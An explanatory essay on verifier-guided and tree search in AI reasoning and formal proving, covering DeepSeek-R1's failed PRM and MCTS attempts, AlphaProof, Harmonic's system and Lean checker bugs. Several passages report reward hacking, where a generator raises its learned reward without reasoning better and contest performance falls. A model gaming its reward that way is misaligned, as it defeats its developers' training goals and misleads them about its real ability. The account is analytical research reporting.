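Developers of large AI systems have also tried stepwise search but publish little about the results. One of the few first-hand accounts is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek explains how it trained its reasoning model R1. An appendix lists PRMs and MCTS as unsuccessful attempts.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

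DeepSeek gives three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, it's hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it's hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. Third, DeepSeek considers reward hacking inevitable with a learned PRM, meaning that the generator learns to raise its score without reasoning better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computation and complicates training.

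DeepSeek modeled its MCTS on AlphaZero. It prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then searched over those steps with a pre-trained value model. It trained both the generator and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle. Text allows far more continuations than a chess position allows moves, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each prefix, but this could leave the search stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model guided every step, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the generator to keep improving.

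Most of these complaints concern training, not search with a fixed generator. DeepSeek acknowledges that a PRM can rerank finished answers well and assist guided search, and that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can improve answers. It also cautions that its failed attempts don't prove that the methods can't work.

DeepSeek instead used rules to reward R1's reasoning, for example by checking final answers against a key or running programs on test cases. For helpfulness, it used a learned reward model and observed reward hacking. As training continued, the reward rose while performance on programming-contest problems fell. The reward model scored complete replies, so the result isn't direct evidence about PRMs.

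R1 also searches to some extent within a single output, since it learned to check its reasoning and go back when an approach fails. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it averaged 79.8% in one attempt. A majority vote of 64 attempts solved 26 problems (86.7%), and a perfect verifier choosing among the same attempts would have solved 27 (90.0% coverage). A better search could have helped with the other three, and DeepSeek suggests that MCTS could complement long reasoning.

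### What such reports leave out

DeepSeek reports no accuracy figures for either attempt and no comparison with another method at equal computation, so we can't tell whether search made the model worse, helped too little to justify the extra computation, or needed a better verifier.

*DeepSearch* (2025) had more success with MCTS in training. It used the search to explore solutions while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on rewards based on checkable answers. The search picks the most promising prefix anywhere in the tree instead of descending from the question each time. An ablation that added the parts of the method one at a time showed gains from this kind of exploration and from giving separate credit to individual steps. The result shows that MCTS can be useful in training, but it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's experience, since R1 is hundreds of times larger.

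Published accounts may also be unrepresentative. A company that finds an effective search method has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and one whose method fails may not bother to report the failure. Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished system uses verifier-guided search, or how much the search improves its results.

Google DeepMind and the company Harmonic have described large systems that use value-guided search to write formal proofs. Harmonic's paper, *Aristotle* (2025), lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 among the systems that applied MCTS to proofs in Lean, so DeepSeek had used MCTS with an exact checker before reporting difficulties with it in general reasoning.

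### How proof search works

In Lean, a person or program usually builds a proof from commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which consists of the current assumptions and the remaining goals. A tactic is therefore a natural step for a search, and Lean can immediately check whether it is valid.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this kind of search from HyperTree Proof Search, which adapted MCTS to proofs, to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which added a value network like AlphaZero's. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search, a form of MCTS, uses this estimate instead of a rollout. At each new state, the network proposes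 six tactics and Lean runs them. The search discards invalid tactics and merges those that lead to the same state.

If the network estimates that k tactics remain, the state's score is 0.99^(k − 1). An estimate of 5 tactics gives 0.96, and an estimate of 30 gives 0.75.

Some tactics split a goal into several parts that all need proof. A proof by induction, for example, has a base case and an inductive step. AlphaProof gives priority to the part it estimates to be hardest, because proving the easy parts is useless if the hard one fails.

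Lean removes several of the difficulties DeepSeek described. It defines the steps and checks their validity. Finished proofs supply training targets for the value network, since the system can count how many tactics remained at each state. But a valid tactic isn't necessarily useful, so the search also needs a value estimate.

### What a wrong value estimate does

Suppose a search has two branches. No sequence of valid tactics can prove branch A's goal, but the network estimates that 5 tactics will. Branch B needs 12 more tactics, but the network estimates 30. A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.75, so the search works mainly on A at first, but it can't complete a proof there. B's exploration bonus grows in the meantime. AlphaProof never commits to an intermediate tactic, so it can return to B until its budget runs out.

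The wrong estimates therefore delay the proof or cause the search to miss it. On an ordinary math problem, a search guided by a PRM could return a wrong answer from branch A because that answer scored highest.

The search can also miss a necessary tactic when the network underrates a state. With Hubert and colleagues' published settings, a state receives a second set of six proposals only after about 2,150 visits. If the first six don't include the necessary tactic, the search may never visit an underrated state often enough to sample more.

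Proof search can sometimes show that a branch is a dead end by proving the negation of a goal, which means the goal is unprovable if Lean's logic is consistent. Harmonic's system can try this at any state with a single goal.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these problems, a language model generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them. It disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for a third. Failure to disprove a candidate is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

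Value errors can also persist through training. Harmonic trains its value function on states that the search proved, and on nearby states that it disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. A provable state that the search failed to solve may therefore count as bad, which could make later searches avoid similar states. The system would then miss proofs, but it still couldn't accept a false one.

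#### Errors in the checking software

This protection depends on the software that runs the checks. While AlphaProof works on one goal, its environment temporarily closes the others with a placeholder axiom that could prove anything. Hubert and colleagues therefore run every finished proof through the standard Lean program and check that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that Lean REPL, a tool for interacting with Lean, had accepted some invalid proofs. They exported all the proofs their system found as ordinary Lean code and verified them again. Such bugs matter more in a long search, which tries many unusual sequences of tactics and stops at the first one the software accepts.

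### Results with more search

Within a single search, a larger budget can't turn a success into a failure, because the search stops once Lean accepts a proof. The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation. MiniF2F contains mainly high-school competition problems, formal-imo contains 258 past IMO problems, and PutnamBench contains problems from a US undergraduate contest. TPUs are Google's AI chips.

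| Computation per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching with 360 times as much computation solved about 27 more of the IMO problems, a gain of roughly 1.2 percentage points per doubling. Most of the gain came from number theory, where the success rate rose from 38.6% to 61.3%. It rose from 44.8% to 53.1% in algebra and only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. More search evidently helps little when the network seldom proposes the right ideas.

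In the last two rows, AlphaProof generated variants of each problem and trained on them before searching again. This training changes the network, so more computation doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. On miniF2F, the rate was 0.2 points lower after 50 TPU days of training than with 12 TPU hours of search.

Training also reduced the amount of search AlphaProof needed. The final network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search iterations, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. Training improved both the tactic proposals and the value estimates, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

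These results don't establish that stepwise search is the best use of computation, even with an exact checker. A system can also sample complete proofs and check them with Lean. Kripner and Straka report that Goedel-Prover-V2, a language model that writes proofs as text, solved 88.1% of miniF2F-test with 32 attempts, while their search system, NanoProof, solved 50.8% with 16. But NanoProof is a small model built from scratch with modest computing resources, and the stronger systems start from large pre-trained language models. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete at equal computation.

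It is also uncertain how much the learned value estimates help. According to Kripner and Straka, the developers of another system, BFS-Prover, argue that simple best-first search without a learned value estimate can do better than MCTS when the generator is a large pre-trained model. Nobody has established whether this also holds for systems like AlphaProof, which split proofs into separate goals and train a value network.

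Search and long reasoning can work together. Harmonic's generator reasons in text before it proposes each step, and a separate process drafts an informal proof and divides it into smaller results for the search to prove. The system also trains on its own attempts at a problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, but that score doesn't show how much search contributed.

### Proving the wrong statement

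Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement Lean was given. Suppose a problem concerns numbers x with x < 1 or x > 2, but the translator writes "and" instead of "or". No number satisfies both conditions, so any conclusion follows from them, and Lean would correctly accept a proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

Hubert and colleagues found errors of this kind in miniF2F, including statements that were false or had contradictory assumptions, and corrected them before testing AlphaProof. Automatic translation makes such errors more common. Their system correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems, but only a third of the combinatorics problems.

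For the 2024 IMO, experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. They had not managed to translate one of the combinatorics problems by the end of the first day. Two independent mathematicians later gave AlphaProof's three solutions full marks.

A mistranslation does less damage elsewhere in these systems. AlphaProof can learn from any formal statement it can prove or disprove, even if the statement doesn't match the original problem. In Harmonic's system, a badly translated intermediate result may be useless or waste computation, but it can't make the proof of the main theorem invalid, because Lean still checks the complete proof.

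Selection can make mistranslations of the main problem more common among accepted proofs. Suppose 60 of 100 translated statements are faithful and the search proves 40% of them, but it proves 60% of the unfaithful ones because many of the mistakes make the problem easier. It then proves 24 faithful statements and 24 unfaithful ones, so half of the accepted proofs are for the wrong problem, even though only 40% of the translations were wrong. Lean can't distinguish the two groups, so a person or a learned model has to compare the statements with the original problems. Harmonic uses a learned judge for a similar purpose when it selects training data, and such a judge can make the same kinds of errors as other learned verifiers.
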